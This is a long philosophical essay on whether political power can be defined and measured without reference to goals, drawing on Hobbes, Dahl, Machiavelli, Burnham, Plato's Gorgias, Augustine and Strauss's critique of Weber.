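# Can power be analysed and measured without reference to the goals it serves?

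## What it means to measure power without goals

Power is the ability to bring things about, and in politics it is mainly the ability to get other people to do things. Writers have discussed it since Plato and Aristotle, but most systematic attempts to measure it date from the twentieth century. Almost everyone accepts that some people, offices and states have more power than others, but there is disagreement about whether one can say what power is, and how much of it someone has, without saying what it is for.

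Some comparisons of power seem to require no knowledge of anybody's goals. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl took it as agreed that Stalin was more powerful than Roosevelt "in a great many ways", and a reader can accept this without sharing Stalin's aims or knowing much about them. Money is also fungible, meaning that it serves many purposes about equally well, so whoever has more of it seems better placed whatever they want. The difficulty arises when two people can do different things. Somebody then has to decide which of those things count, and for how much, and it is hard to see what they could base that decision on other than somebody's goals.

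Whether power can be measured without reference to goals is often confused with whether it can be described without ethical judgement. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that a political concept such as liberty always involves an ethical theory, as van der Bijl (2019) recounts in *Ethical detachment in defining freedom*. If the same is true of power, no purely descriptive account of it can succeed. But describing someone's goals does not require judging them ethically. An analyst can use the fact that a tyrant wants to conquer his neighbour to work out how powerful the tyrant is, while thinking the conquest abominable.

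### Four definitions

Thomas Hobbes opened *Of Power, Worth, Dignity, Honour and Worthiness*, the tenth chapter of his *Leviathan* (1651), by defining a man's power as "his present means, to obtain some future apparent Good". The means include strength, prudence and eloquence, which Hobbes calls natural powers. They also include riches, reputation and friends, which he calls instrumental, because people get them through their natural powers or through luck and use them to get more. (He went on to argue that people seek ever more power.)

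This definition includes a goal, since a means is always a means to something. "Good" here means good to the agent. Hobbes says in his sixth chapter that whatever a man desires is what he "for his part calleth Good", and that nothing is good simply and absolutely. A course of action is an "apparent" good if, as far as the person can see, its good consequences outweigh its bad ones. To apply the definition, the analyst therefore has to know what someone wants and expects, but does not have to approve of it. Hobbes observed that the ancients celebrated Jupiter for his adulteries and Mercury for his thefts, because honour depends on the opinion of power, whether or not the deed is just.

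Bertrand Russell (1938), in *The Forms of Power*, defined power as "the production of intended effects", and the word "intended" brings goals into the definition. He concluded that power is a quantity, and that of two men with similar desires, one has more power if he achieves everything the other achieves and something else besides. Without the condition of similar desires, a man who wanted very little and got it could count as more powerful than an emperor who wanted much more and didn't get it all. In the previous chapter, *Leaders and Followers*, Russell had said that one reason people want power is that it lets them realise more of their desires than they otherwise could.

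"Production" is also a stronger word than "getting". *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2012) discusses the proposal that some people get what they want without trying, and that this is luck rather than power. A farmer who gets the rain he hoped for has no power over the weather, but he would appear to have some if we measured power by counting satisfied desires.

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the chance, within a social relationship, of carrying out one's own will even against resistance. This definition involves two people's goals, because people resist only when they want something different.

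Dahl's definition, which Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, describes as a simplified version of Weber's, drops the will. A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. Dahl turned this into a number, which he called M:

M = P(B does x, given that A does w) − P(B does x, given that A does not do w)

Dahl's example is a student, Jones, who has about one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl politely asks him to read it and the chance doesn't change, M, the measure of power, is zero, and Dahl has no power over him in this matter, at least by that means. If Dahl threatens to fail him and the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, M is 0.98. The formula doesn't refer to what Dahl wants. It even allows for negative power, as when a father asks his son to stay at home and mow the lawn and the boy invariably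 responds by going swimming. Under Russell's definition, the father would have no power there, since he intended the opposite. The researcher must still decide which responses count as positive. Dahl expected that researchers would often use the actors' intentions to do this, but he insisted that intention is not the only possible criterion.

William Riker's *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (1964) sets alongside Dahl's definition a simpler one, that power is the ability to restrict outcomes. People control the future to the degree that they can narrow down what may happen. This definition appears to involve no goal, but a qualification in brackets allows the narrowing to concern the range "or value of" outcomes. While the range of outcomes is a feature of the situation, their value has to be their value to somebody, so on that reading the definition does involve a goal.

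### What a bare claim about power leaves out

Hobbes's and Russell's wording covers *power to*, the ability to bring something about, although Russell was mainly interested in power over people. Weber and Dahl defined *power over*, the ability to affect or direct other people. Parietti argues that these are a single notion, since power over someone that is not a power to do, obtain or hinder anything would not be power. His more serious objection to Dahl's formula and others like it is that they are circular. "Can" means "has the power to", so saying that A has power if A can get B to act uses the idea of power to define power. This circularity is a fault, but it does not introduce a goal, because "can" expresses possibility, and Parietti himself proposes that power is a kind of possibility. Goals do enter a related definition by the philosopher John Searle, whom Parietti quotes. Searle defines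 power over a person as the ability to intentionally get them to do what one wants.

To say that the President has some power over Congress is, in Dahl's words, not empty but not very useful either. One has to add the *scope* of the power, meaning the matters on which someone has it, and its *domain*, meaning the people over whom they have it. (Dahl called these people respondents, and used "domain" for the resources behind the power.)

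It also matters whether the claim is about a resource, a capacity or an exercise of power. The President's veto is a resource. His ability to stop a bill by threatening a veto is a capacity, and he exercises it when he makes the threat and the bill dies. Dahl regarded resources as inert, and thought one could learn about power by comparing them only so far as one could infer the responses they could produce. Hobbes had made a similar point about riches, which he thought were power when joined with generosity, because they then win friends and servants, but otherwise only expose their owner to envy. The opposite mistake is to see power only where somebody visibly uses it. Parietti notes that critics of Dahl have labelled this the "exercise fallacy". A veto that nobody dares to provoke may shape every bill that reaches the floor. Power is therefore awkward to measure, because resources are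 easy to count and exercises are easy to observe, but the definitions are mostly about capacity, which one has to infer.

### Three questions

Asking whether power can be measured without goals raises three questions: whether the definition of power mentions goals, whether measuring power requires someone to weight goals against each other, and whether the analyst must judge which goals are good. Discussions of power often treat these as one question, but answering one doesn't answer the others. Hobbes's definition mentions goals but doesn't require a moral judgement about them. Dahl's definition doesn't mention goals, but he needs weights to compare two people's power.

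Dahl could bring each of ten students to an examination on a Friday afternoon with a probability close to one. The New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the legal limit. Dahl thought no one could say who had more power unless they treated the two relationships as comparable, because he saw no valid way to combine scope, the number of people and the change in probability into a single scale. Counting the people influenced does not solve the problem, since nobody considers influence over 49 undergraduates equivalent to influence over 49 senators.

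The same difficulty appears in real data. Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 United States senators by their influence on the Senate between 1946 and 1954, once for foreign policy and once for tax and economic policy. They measured influence as the difference between how often measures passed when a senator voted for them and how often they passed when he voted against them. A senator who merely guesses the winning side will look influential by this method, a weakness Dahl called the problem of the chameleon. Even without that problem, the two rankings do not combine into one. Senator Hayden ranked first on foreign policy but in the middle group on tax and economic policy, while Senator Millikin ranked second on tax and economic policy but in the lowest group on foreign policy. Which of them had more power over the Senate depends on how much each subject counts.

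Dahl answered that researchers must decide what to treat as comparable based on the purpose of their research. The measure then depends on the researcher's purposes rather than the senators' own goals, but it need not involve any moral judgement. Someone studying tax policy gives weight to votes on taxes because taxes are the subject, and may have no view on whether they should go up.

The political philosopher Ian Carter drew a distinction in a 2015 essay that is useful for the moral question. A concept is *value-free* if its definition contains no evaluative terms. It is *value-neutral* if using it does not imply that one of a set of competing ethical views is superior to the rest. Carter's own examples, which van der Bijl examines, concern freedom and justice, and they show that a concept can have either property without the other. Hillel Steiner defines a person as unfree to do something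 if and only if another person's action would make it impossible. This definition contains no evaluative terms, but the concept is not value-neutral, and it is the basis of Steiner's particular theory of justice. John Rawls's concept of justice as equal liberty is defined in evaluative terms, yet people whose ethical theories otherwise diverge can share it.

Carter did not claim complete detachment. He thought that no concept could be neutral among all conceivable ethical views, and he denied that political concepts such as freedom are *value-independent*, meaning that their definitions can be justified without appeal to ethical considerations. (Radoilska, in *Distinguishing Value-Neutrality from Value-Independence*, credits the philosopher Matthew Kramer with a related distinction.) This makes Dworkin's objection, that descriptive theorists imagine they can step outside morality and say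 something about it from there, much weaker. The objection counts against value-independence, but it does not show that a definition of power must contain an evaluative word. Hobbes's definition contains none once one replaces "good" with "desired", as he says one may.

### Two positions compared

Suppose a politician can take one of two offices, each of which lets her choose one project for her town. Office X offers a hospital or a school, and office Y offers a bridge, a road or a harbour. If we count the possible outcomes, Y gives her more power, by three to two. But if she wants the hospital, only X lets her get it. A more cautious test is set inclusion, by which one position gives more power than another only if it offers everything the other offers and something more. By that test, neither office ranks above the other.

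Russell imagined two artists who both want to paint good pictures and to become rich. One paints good pictures and the other becomes rich, and Russell saw no way of estimating which has more power. Dahl imagined that he could get his son to bathe and brush his teeth, while a neighbour could get his own son to serve him breakfast in bed. He described inclusion, where one scope contains the other, as the narrowest standard for comparing such scopes, and a count of comparable responses as the opposite extreme. He thought no general theory could choose between these standards.

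Under a *goal-relative* measure, an agent's power is how well it can achieve the goals it actually has. Suppose the politician's utility function, which represents how much she values each final outcome, assigns 1 to the hospital and 0 to everything else. The best she can do is then 1 in X and 0 in Y. This gives a definite ranking, X above Y, but only for her, and the ranking reverses for a colleague who wants the harbour.

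A *goal-general* measure counts or averages over many goals that an agent might have. Imagine five possible politicians, each of whom wants exactly one of the five projects. If all five carry equal weight, X scores 2/5 and Y scores 3/5. If the politicians who want the hospital and the school carry a weight of 0.3 each and the other three share the remaining 0.4, X scores 0.6 and Y scores 0.4. The order has flipped, although what each office can do has not changed. If the weights come from a survey of what politicians want, they are ordinary facts. If an analyst chooses them on the grounds that health and education matter more than transport, the measure is no longer value-neutral, even though its formula still contains no evaluative term.

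A measure is *goal-free* if no goal appears in its definition. The plain count and set inclusion are both goal-free. But the count ranks X and Y in the same order as the average with equal weights, so leaving goals out of the definition has not removed the weighting. The count also depends on the outcome division, the choice of which possible futures count as different outcomes. Someone who regards the bridge, the road and the harbour as three versions of a transport link will count two outcomes for X and one for Y. Dahl's neighbour could likewise treat bathing and brushing one's teeth as a single outcome, getting ready for bed.

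Ranking positions by set inclusion requires no weights. If Y offered the hospital and the school as well as its own three projects, it would rank above X, and no politician would do worse in Y than in X, whatever she wanted. Without that addition, the test cannot rank the two offices, or any two positions that each offer something the other lacks.

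## Machiavelli's account of how princes gain and keep power

Niccolò Machiavelli, a Florentine diplomat, wrote *The Prince* after losing his post in 1512. It is a short book of advice on how a single ruler wins and keeps a state. Many readers consider it the first study of power that leaves ethics out. Brdar (2026), for instance, credits Machiavelli with introducing the principle that later writers called value-neutral inquiry, and thinks political science could not have developed without it.

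This praise conflates two claims, that people can study power without approving of its use and that they can study it without reference to any goal. *The Prince* is useful for separating them because Machiavelli judges dozens of rulers, and readers can check which standard he uses each time.

### The effectual truth

In chapter 15, Machiavelli says he will follow the truth of the matter rather than the imagination of it. His phrase is *verità effettuale*, translated in the version Classics of Strategy quotes as "effectual truth", which means roughly the truth that shows in results. He complains that other writers have pictured republics and principalities that nobody has ever seen. He gives no names, but Plato is an obvious candidate, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Niccolò Machiavelli* treats Machiavelli's critique of such schemes as a challenge to a whole tradition of political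 philosophy.

He breaks with them for a practical reason, because people live so differently from how they should that a ruler who attends only to the ideal will ruin himself. A prince who wants to keep his position must therefore know how to do wrong, and do it or not as necessity requires.

Machiavelli lists the qualities for which people praise or blame princes, such as generosity and meanness or mercy and cruelty, and he grants that a prince with all the good ones would deserve the highest praise. But he thinks nobody can have them all, so he advises a prince to take most care to avoid the vices that would lose him his state, and not to worry much about the others. The moral words keep their ordinary meanings, and Machiavelli does not claim that a wrong act becomes right because it keeps a prince in power. But when he decides what a prince should do, he asks only whether an action will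 keep or lose the state.

The next three chapters apply this test to one quality at a time. A prince who wants a name for generosity has to spend visibly, so he runs out of money and taxes his subjects heavily. Many people end up hating him, and few have gained anything. A miserly prince can pay for a war out of his savings. But the advice changes with the prince's situation. Julius Caesar needed to be generous while he was rising, and would have destroyed his own government if he had lived and gone on spending. A commander whose army lives off plunder should also give freely, since he is giving away other people's property.

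Machiavelli argues that it is safer for a prince to be feared than loved. People choose whether to love him, and they drop the obligations of love when these become inconvenient, whereas fear depends on punishment, which the prince controls. He must still avoid being hated, chiefly by not taking his subjects' property or their women. Machiavelli also says a prince should not keep a promise when keeping it would hurt him and his reasons for making it have gone. He adds that this would be bad advice if all men were good.

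Each piece of advice has the form "if you want to keep the state, do this". A reader can accept it as true without wanting any particular prince to keep his state, and a conspirator could use the same chapters to work out which princes are vulnerable.

### How to measure the strength of a principality

According to its title, chapter 10 is about how to measure the strength of all principalities. Machiavelli's test is whether a prince can support himself with his own resources when necessary, or always needs help from others. A prince passes if he has enough men or money to raise an army that can meet any attacker in the field, and fails if he has to shelter behind walls. Machiavelli advises princes who fail the test to fortify and provision their towns, give up defending the countryside, and avoid making their people hate them.

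This test sorts princes into two classes rather than scoring them. The result also depends on a prince's neighbours, since an army that can face any likely attacker in one region may be too small in another.

Machiavelli's best example of safety behind walls is the free cities of Germany, which nobody attacks lightly. They own little land around them and obey the emperor only when it suits them. They have ditches, walls and artillery. They also keep a year's food, drink and fuel in public stores and can give the common people work during a siege. Machiavelli thought it almost impossible to keep an army in the field for a whole year without interruption, so the stores would probably outlast the besiegers.

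These cities are strong only at keeping what they have. Ranked by how much territory they could conquer, they would be near the bottom, well below an ambitious prince with a large hired army. Machiavelli regards that prince as insecure and the cities as safe because Chapter 10 measures strength relative to a particular goal, keeping the state.

Keeping the state also explains why Machiavelli cares whose soldiers they are. Mercenaries, he says in chapter 12, will not die for their small wages, and a capable mercenary captain is a danger to his employer. Auxiliaries, meaning troops borrowed from another ruler, are worse: if they lose, the prince is finished, and if they win, he is their captive. The Florentines once brought in ten thousand Frenchmen to take Pisa, and Machiavelli thought they had never been in greater danger. Anyone who simply counted soldiers would have recorded a large increase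 in Florentine strength. (Modern indices of national power also count men and money.)

The test in chapter 10 gives the wrong result for one kind of state, the ecclesiastical principality. Machiavelli says in chapter 11 that popes and other ecclesiastical princes do not defend their states or govern their subjects, yet nobody takes the states away and the subjects do not rebel. By the standard of chapter 10 these rulers should be weak, but Machiavelli calls their principalities the only secure and happy ones. He thus treats having one's own forces as evidence that a prince can keep his state, but when a prince keeps his state without them, Machiavelli still counts it as secure.

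Machiavelli can apply this measure without asking what a prince wants his state for. A prince must stay in power to do almost anything he wants to do as a prince, such as building churches or enriching his cousins. Keeping the state is therefore an instrumental goal for nearly every prince, and perhaps a final goal for some. The measure would mislead only about an unusual ruler, such as one who would rather abdicate than fight. It also requires no moral judgement, since it applies in the same way to a usurper and a lawful heir.

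### Cesare Borgia and Agathocles

Cesare Borgia, the son of Pope Alexander VI, conquered a state in central Italy with the help of his father and French troops. In chapter 7, Machiavelli analyses the difficulty Borgia then faced, which was that the next pope might take the state back. Borgia planned four precautions. He would exterminate the families of the lords he had dispossessed, so that a new pope could not use them as a pretext. He would also win over the gentlemen of Rome, gain control of the college of cardinals, and acquire enough power before his father died to withstand the first attack alone.

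By the time Alexander died in 1503, Borgia had achieved the first three. But he had consolidated only one province, the Romagna, and he was dangerously ill and caught between two hostile armies. He soon lost everything. Machiavelli nevertheless writes that he does not know how to blame Borgia, and offers him as a model to anyone who rises through luck or other people's arms. He faults Borgia only for letting a cardinal he had injured become Pope Julius II.

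Machiavelli judges Borgia's capacity and discounts his fall. His evidence is that the Romagna waited for Borgia for more than a month, and that in Rome his enemies could do nothing against him even when he was half dead. This is a reasonable way to separate power from luck, but also a convenient one, because an admirer can say of almost any fallen ruler that he would have survived in better health. Part of Machiavelli's case rests on Borgia's own word, since Borgia told him that he had foreseen everything that might happen when his father died, except that he would be on the point of death himself.

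Machiavelli's praise of Borgia is also conditional. He recommends Borgia's example to whoever considers it necessary to secure a new principality, win friends, and overcome opponents by force or fraud, so someone with other aims has no reason to imitate Borgia.

Agathocles, the subject of chapter 8, succeeded where Borgia failed. He was a potter's son who rose through the army to become praetor of Syracuse, in Sicily. One morning he called the people and the senate together as if to discuss public business, and at a signal his soldiers killed all the senators and the richest citizens. He then held the city without civil strife. When the Carthaginians besieged him, he left part of his army to defend the walls, attacked Africa with the rest, and forced them to make terms.

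Machiavelli denies that it is *virtù* to kill fellow citizens and betray friends. Such methods, he writes, "may gain empire, but not glory". The remark about glory could be read as a fact about reputation, in the way that Hobbes treated honour as a matter of opinion, but the denial of *virtù* is harder to read that way. *Virtù* is his word for the energy and skill with which a ruler masters events. If it meant only that, the massacre should count as *virtù*, because it worked. Yet in the sentence after the one about glory, he uses the same word for the courage with which Agathocles got into and out of dangers. He seems to attach a moral condition to the word and then drop it.

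It is also hard to see why Agathocles should fail this condition when Borgia passes it. Borgia killed as many of the dispossessed lords as he could reach, and trapped a group of his own former captains at Sinigaglia. One of them, Oliverotto, had seized Fermo by murdering his uncle at a banquet.

Machiavelli therefore includes evaluation in his book but keeps it out of his explanations. He asks why Agathocles lived safely for so long when other cruel rulers could not hold their states even in peacetime. He answers that Agathocles used cruelty well, a phrase he half apologises for. A ruler uses cruelty well if he commits it all at once, out of a need for security, and continues it only if he can turn it to his subjects' benefit. He uses it badly if it starts small and grows, because his subjects then never feel safe and he must always keep a knife in his hand. A reader who finds this repellent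 can still ask whether it is true. "Well" means well for keeping the state, and even the subjects' benefit enters the argument because people who feel secure are easier to win over.

### Is there an ethics in the text?

Isaiah Berlin, writing in The New York Review of Books in 1971, counted more than twenty theories of what Machiavelli was doing. In one of them, which Berlin attributes to the philosopher Ernst Cassirer among others, Machiavelli is a cold technician who would have offered his discoveries to liberators and despots alike. Machiavelli's advice to both conspirators and their intended victims supports this reading. The last chapter of *The Prince* counts against it, because it appeals for someone to free Italy from foreign armies, and Berlin thought no detached observer could have written it.

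A remark in chapter 9 also counts against it. Machiavelli says there that the people's aim is more righteous than the nobles', because the nobles want to oppress and the people only want not to be oppressed. His practical argument for courting the people does not need this claim, since he also argues that there are too many of them for a prince to protect himself against.

The Italian philosopher Benedetto Croce credited Machiavelli with establishing that politics is autonomous. Medieval Catholic doctrine had made politics a branch of morality and treated whatever departed from morality as evil. According to Croce (1949), in *Una questione che forse non si chiuderà mai*, Machiavelli replied that politics is a vital force with an existence of its own, neither morality nor its negation. In Croce's view, Machiavelli did not deny morality. He was one of the most sorrowful moral spirits in history,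 and never worked out how morality and politics were related. This reading has support in *The Prince*, where Machiavelli calls keeping faith praiseworthy immediately before explaining that the princes who did great things cared little about it.

Croce did find one real error. In the *Discourses*, his longer book on republics, Machiavelli excuses Romulus for killing his brother Remus on the ground that founding Rome required a single will. Croce traced this to determinism, which implies that if every event in history follows necessarily from earlier causes, the murder did too. He rejected that premise and held that crimes matter in history only through the horror and correction they provoke. But Machiavelli's claim assumes only that two quarrelling brothers could not have founded Rome, not that all of history is determined, and one can dispute that narrower assumption on the evidence.

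Croce's autonomous politics also has standards. He held that every concept of value has an opposite, as true has false and useful has harmful. He placed politics within what he called vitality or "economicity", which he distinguished from morality. Calling an act useful means comparing it with something that somebody wants.

Berlin disagreed with Croce. He found no trace of anguish in Machiavelli's political works, plays or letters. He also thought it a mistake to see politics in Machiavelli as mere technique, a set of rules for getting x regardless of whether x is worth having. He argued that Machiavelli's ultimate end was a strong, united and morally regenerated homeland on the model of the Roman Republic. In the ethics of the ancient city, the purposes of the community are the highest values, and an individual's duties follow from them. Berlin thought Machiavelli was choosing this pagan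 morality over the Christian one.

Much of Berlin's evidence comes from outside *The Prince*. Machiavelli wrote in a letter that he loved his country more than his soul. In the *Discourses* he says that when a country's safety is at stake, nobody should consider whether an action is just or unjust. He also despises Giovanpaolo Baglioni for not daring to kill Julius II when he had him at his mercy. This evidence shows what Machiavelli cared about, but not that his analysis of power depends on it. His advice on using cruelty well would also serve a usurper who cared nothing for his country, and the test in chapter 10 of *The Prince* would apply to that usurper too.

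A passage Berlin quotes from the *Discourses* shows how small the difference can be. Philip of Macedon moved whole populations from province to province as shepherds move their flocks. Machiavelli calls such means cruel and un-Christian, and says it would be better to live as a private citizen than to rule by ruining so many people. But he adds that anyone unwilling to take the humane course must follow the evil one if he wants to keep his power. Berlin sees two rival moral codes here, but one can just as easily see a moral judgement followed by a technical one. That reading is close to Croce's, without the anguish Croce attributes to Machiavelli.

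The political philosopher Erica Benner goes further than either of them in *Machiavelli's Ethics* (2009) and *Machiavelli's Prince* (2013). She treats Machiavelli as a moral thinker who wrote much of *The Prince* ironically, so that a careful reader would learn to distrust the conduct he appears to admire. Spinoza and Rousseau had already read the book as a warning against tyrants. Several passages fit this reading. Borgia, the supposed model, rose through luck and other people's soldiers and came to ruin. Machiavelli says in chapter 13 that nothing is so unstable as power not founded on one's own strength. He withholds the word *virtù* from Agathocles's murders. And a good deal of his advice on security is to avoid oppressing people or taking their property, so the prudent course is often also the decent one.

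The hypothesis that Machiavelli is being ironic is hard to test, because its defenders can count any passage that contradicts it as more irony. Machiavelli praises Borgia again in chapter 13, for learning to rely on his own troops, and gives no obvious sign of reservation.

Croce, Berlin and Benner disagree mainly about why Machiavelli cared about the security of states and how much he thought it could excuse. On all three readings, his practical advice serves a goal. This is true even when he is read as a technician, because a technician's rules are still rules for achieving something.

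### Burnham's science of power

James Burnham, a professor at New York University, tried to turn Machiavelli's approach into a science. The Russell Kirk Center's *Only Power Restrains Power* recounts that he was a leading American Trotskyist who left his party some months after the Nazi-Soviet Pact of 1939. In *The Machiavellians*, Burnham (1943) presented Machiavelli as the founder of a tradition that several modern theorists had continued.

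*The Truth about the Elite* (2025), a chapter of a biography of Burnham, describes his method. The analyst records how rulers gain, use and lose power, then generalises from these records and tests the generalisations against later events. The analyst gives little weight to what rulers say, because Burnham distinguished the "formal meaning" of political language from its "real meaning". Dante's *De Monarchia* formally argues for a universal empire and peace, but Burnham considered it propaganda for one Italian faction. The Democratic platform of 1932 promised spending cuts and a balanced budget, but Franklin Roosevelt then expanded the government.

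Burnham took most of his generalisations from theorists of elites. The Italian political scientist Gaetano Mosca held that in every society, whatever its constitution, a minority rules and a majority does not. Robert Michels explained how this happens even in organisations committed to equality. If everyone has an equal say, nothing gets done, so leaders emerge. Crises demand quick decisions, which only a few people can take, and those few then try to extend their power. Michels called this the iron law of oligarchy. Vilfredo Pareto added that a society's fortunes depend on its elite, and that the elite stays vigorous only if able outsiders can enter it. (Burnham also discussed Georges Sorel, but thought him too much of a political extremist to be a true Machiavellian.)

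Goals are part of this science. Howe (1944) explains that Pareto considered an action logical when someone considers his situation, picks a goal that seems desirable and achievable, and chooses adequate means to it. Burnham accordingly called conduct non-logical where its goals are vague or meaningless. He also wrote, in a passage quoted in Powerbase's *James Burnham*, that the primary object of all rulers is to serve their own interest and maintain their power and privilege.

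Machiavelli also gave his princes a single goal, but he used it mainly to advise them. Burnham used it to explain everything rulers do, which made his theory hard to refute. If rulers' words are a disguise and any kindness is an accident, it is not clear what a ruler could do that would count as evidence against the theory. The biography points out that Burnham never fully defined power, although he criticised others for leaving freedom and democracy undefined. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr raised a related objection in his review: if everybody dissembles to gain power, readers have no reason to trust Burnham.

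According to Mattick (1943), Burnham held that Machiavelli had a practical goal and was honest about it, and that Machiavelli separated politics from ethics only in the sense in which every science must. Burnham did not claim to have no values himself. His claim was about method, and it allows an analyst to have goals and still observe accurately, as a doctor who wants her patient to recover can still read the thermometer correctly.

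Burnham subtitled his book *Defenders of Freedom*, and his argument about freedom is a good test of whether he kept to this method. He defined democracy in terms of liberty, and liberty chiefly as the right of the governing elite's opponents to publish their views and organise. He thought liberty could be studied empirically, since anyone could see that the United States had more of it than Germany or Russia. He argued that only power restrains power, and that liberty therefore lasts only where there is public opposition. In his view, even a few thousand protesters could check a government, because they damage the prestige of those who govern.

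The argument so far makes no ethical claims. A dictator could accept all of it and conclude that he ought to arrest the few thousand protesters.

To reach the opposite conclusion, Burnham needed a reason for wanting liberty, and he argued that it promotes the discovery of truth and the development of society. He claimed that England would have adopted the tank sooner and saved lives if there had been more opposition during the First World War, and that the Nazis might have avoided strategic errors such as the invasion of Russia if an opposition in Germany had had more freedom. The German example shows why an appeal to usefulness is not enough. It values liberty for helping a regime achieve its own purposes, and few people who love liberty would count a more successful Nazi war among its benefits. Somebody has to judge which purposes deserve help, and Burnham did so openly when he called despotism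 in the people's name the worst of all systems.

In *Political Truth and Popular Myths*, a review of the book, Croce summarised its thesis as saying that any defence of liberty must rest on a realistic theory of politics. This may well be right, since people who want liberty need to know what protects it. But the theory does not make people want liberty. *The Truth about the Elite* reports that Croce found Burnham's account of rulers plausible but complained that Burnham had discussed liberty purely as a political matter and ignored man's moral nature.

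Machiavelli's account supports the claim that one can study power without approving of its use. His explanation of why Agathocles lasted, and Burnham's of why liberty needs an opposition, are right or wrong whatever the reader thinks of tyrants. (Leo Strauss would have disagreed, since he denied that political science was possible without value judgements.) But Machiavelli's account refutes the claim that one can study power without any end in view. Unless he assumed the aim of keeping the state, he could not say whether the German cities are strong or weak, because they are strong for defence and weak for conquest. Nor could he say that generosity helped Caesar at one stage of his career and would have ruined him at the next.

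## Plato and Leo Strauss against an ethics-free account of power

Machiavelli's explanations assume that a prince wants to keep his state, but a reader can follow them without thinking that he ought to keep it. An older tradition holds that anyone this detached will misunderstand power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writers before Machiavelli tended to think that rulers succeeded when they acted morally, and that their virtue gave them a right to obedience.

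In the twentieth century, Leo Strauss, Eric Voegelin and Alasdair MacIntyre revived versions of this view against social scientists who tried to keep values out of their work. They were conservative in wanting to return to an older way of studying politics, but people of any party can agree with them. MacIntyre, for example, had been a Marxist and remained a critic of capitalism.

Even if Plato's and Strauss's arguments rule out value-free descriptions of power, they may not rule out value-free measurements of it. A historian might need to make a moral judgement to call a tyrant's rule cruel, but not to work out how many people would carry out his orders.

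### Socrates and Polus on the power of tyrants

The classic argument comes from Plato's *Gorgias*, a dialogue of the early fourth century BC that W. R. M. Lamb translated in 1925. Polus, a young teacher of rhetoric, says that orators have the chief power in their cities. Like despots, they can put to death anyone they please, confiscate people's property and send them into exile. Socrates replies that orators and despots have the least power of anyone in their cities. His argument runs as follows:

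1. Power is good for the person who has it.
2. Doing what one thinks best, without intelligence, is not good for the person who does it.
3. Orators and despots do what they think best, but without intelligence.
4. So orators and despots do not have great power.

Polus accepts the first two premises. Socrates invites him to attack the third by proving that rhetoric is an art rather than a kind of flattery, but Polus only protests that Socrates's answers are "shocking, nay, monstrous".

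Socrates then gives a second argument, about what people want. A patient takes unpleasant medicine only because he wants health, and merchants put up with dangerous voyages because they want wealth. Socrates concludes that whenever someone does one thing for the sake of another, he wants only the second. People kill, banish and confiscate for the sake of some good, so a despot who has a man killed does it because he expects to be better off. If he turns out to be worse off, he has done what seemed best to him but not what he wanted.

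A critic should reject the first premise, which Polus accepts when Socrates asks him, that power is by definition good for whoever has it. Polus could have said that power is usually good for its holder, as money is. A man who drinks himself to death on his inheritance was still rich, and a despot whose executions ruin him may still have been powerful. If power is only usually good, the despot's folly shows only that his power did him no good.

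The second argument depends less on that premise. If power is the ability to do what one wants, which is close to Russell's and Searle's definitions, then how much power despots have depends on what they want. Socrates seems to think that everybody wants what is really good for them, even if they don't know what that is. Later in the dialogue he argues that it is worse to do injustice than to suffer it, so a despot who kills an innocent man has harmed himself even if he never regrets it. On this reading, nobody can say how much power a despot has without first knowing what is good for human beings. Hobbes avoided this consequence by writing "apparent Good" in his definition, where Socrates would have wanted the real good.

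But one can also take a despot's wants to be whatever he would say they are. Suppose he wants to be safe, and kills a popular general whose death turns the army against him. He has failed by his own standards. To see this, an observer has to know that he wanted safety and that the killing made him less safe, but doesn't need a theory of the good life.

This weaker version of Socrates's argument shows that anyone who measures power relative to goals has to decide how to treat ignorance. Someone who doesn't know the combination to a safe can turn the dial to any number, including the right ones, but most people would say he can't open it. Similarly, the despot may be able to give an order that would protect him but not know which one it is. Dahl's formula avoids this problem because it measures only whether other people respond. If soldiers nearly always kill the people the despot names, and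 would not have killed them otherwise, his score is close to 1 whether the deaths save or destroy him.

Plato later has Socrates imagine standing in a crowded market with a dagger under his arm and boasting that he has acquired a tyrant's power, since anyone he thinks should die will die. Polus objects that such a man would be punished. Socrates takes this as an admission that doing as one pleases is great power only when it brings some benefit. But Polus could have explained the difference between this man and a tyrant without mentioning benefit. The man with the dagger can kill a stranger, but he can't kill a stranger and go unpunished. A tyrant can do either, so he has more power by the test of set inclusion, regardless of whether murder is wrong.

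### Augustine on kingdoms and robber bands

In the fourth book of *The City of God*, written in the early fifth century, Augustine, bishop of Hippo, asked what kingdoms are without justice except great robber bands. A robber band, he noted, also has a leader, a compact that holds it together and an agreed rule for dividing the loot. If it grows until it occupies cities and subdues peoples, it openly takes the name of kingdom. Augustine says it gets that name because it can no longer be punished, not because it has become less greedy.

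He illustrates this with a story in which Alexander the Great asks a captured pirate what he means by infesting the sea. The pirate answers that he means the same as Alexander does by infesting the world. He says people call him a robber because he has one small ship, and call Alexander an emperor because he has a great fleet.

Augustine argues that only justice makes a moral difference between a king and a bandit. This is a good reason not to call a government legitimate merely because it is strong. But the pirate's joke depends on the two men having the same kind of power in very different amounts. The audience can see that Alexander has far more without deciding whether either man is just. The evidence is the kind Machiavelli would have looked at, such as ships, captured cities and whether anyone can punish the offender.

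Justice may still affect how much power a ruler has. If subjects willingly obey a ruler they consider just, he needs fewer soldiers and can spend the money on something else. But this effect depends on whether the subjects think he is just, which an observer can find out by asking them or by watching what they do when the soldiers leave.

### Strauss's case against Weber

Max Weber, whose definition of power Dahl simplified, was the best-known defender of value-free social science. Strauss, a German political philosopher who had emigrated to the United States, considered Weber the greatest social scientist of the century and made him his main target. Strauss (1949) set out his criticism in lectures at the University of Chicago that became *Natural Right and History* (1953).

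Weber held that facts and values are completely different, so no fact can show that something is valuable. Social science can explain what a value means and how to achieve a given end, but it cannot settle a conflict between ultimate values. Strauss replied that the difference between "is" and "ought" does not establish this limit on social science. If people had genuine knowledge of the right ends, social scientists could use it to guide their research and recommend policies. Strauss therefore concluded that Weber's real reason for excluding values was his belief that no such knowledge exists. Nasser Behnegar's *Leo Strauss's Confrontation with Max Weber* (1997), a sympathetic reading, also argues for re-examining Weber's denial that anyone can have valid knowledge of values. *O Max Weber de Leo Strauss* (2023) objects that Strauss turned Weber into a philosopher with a thesis about the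 eternal struggle of values, and so distorted his social science.

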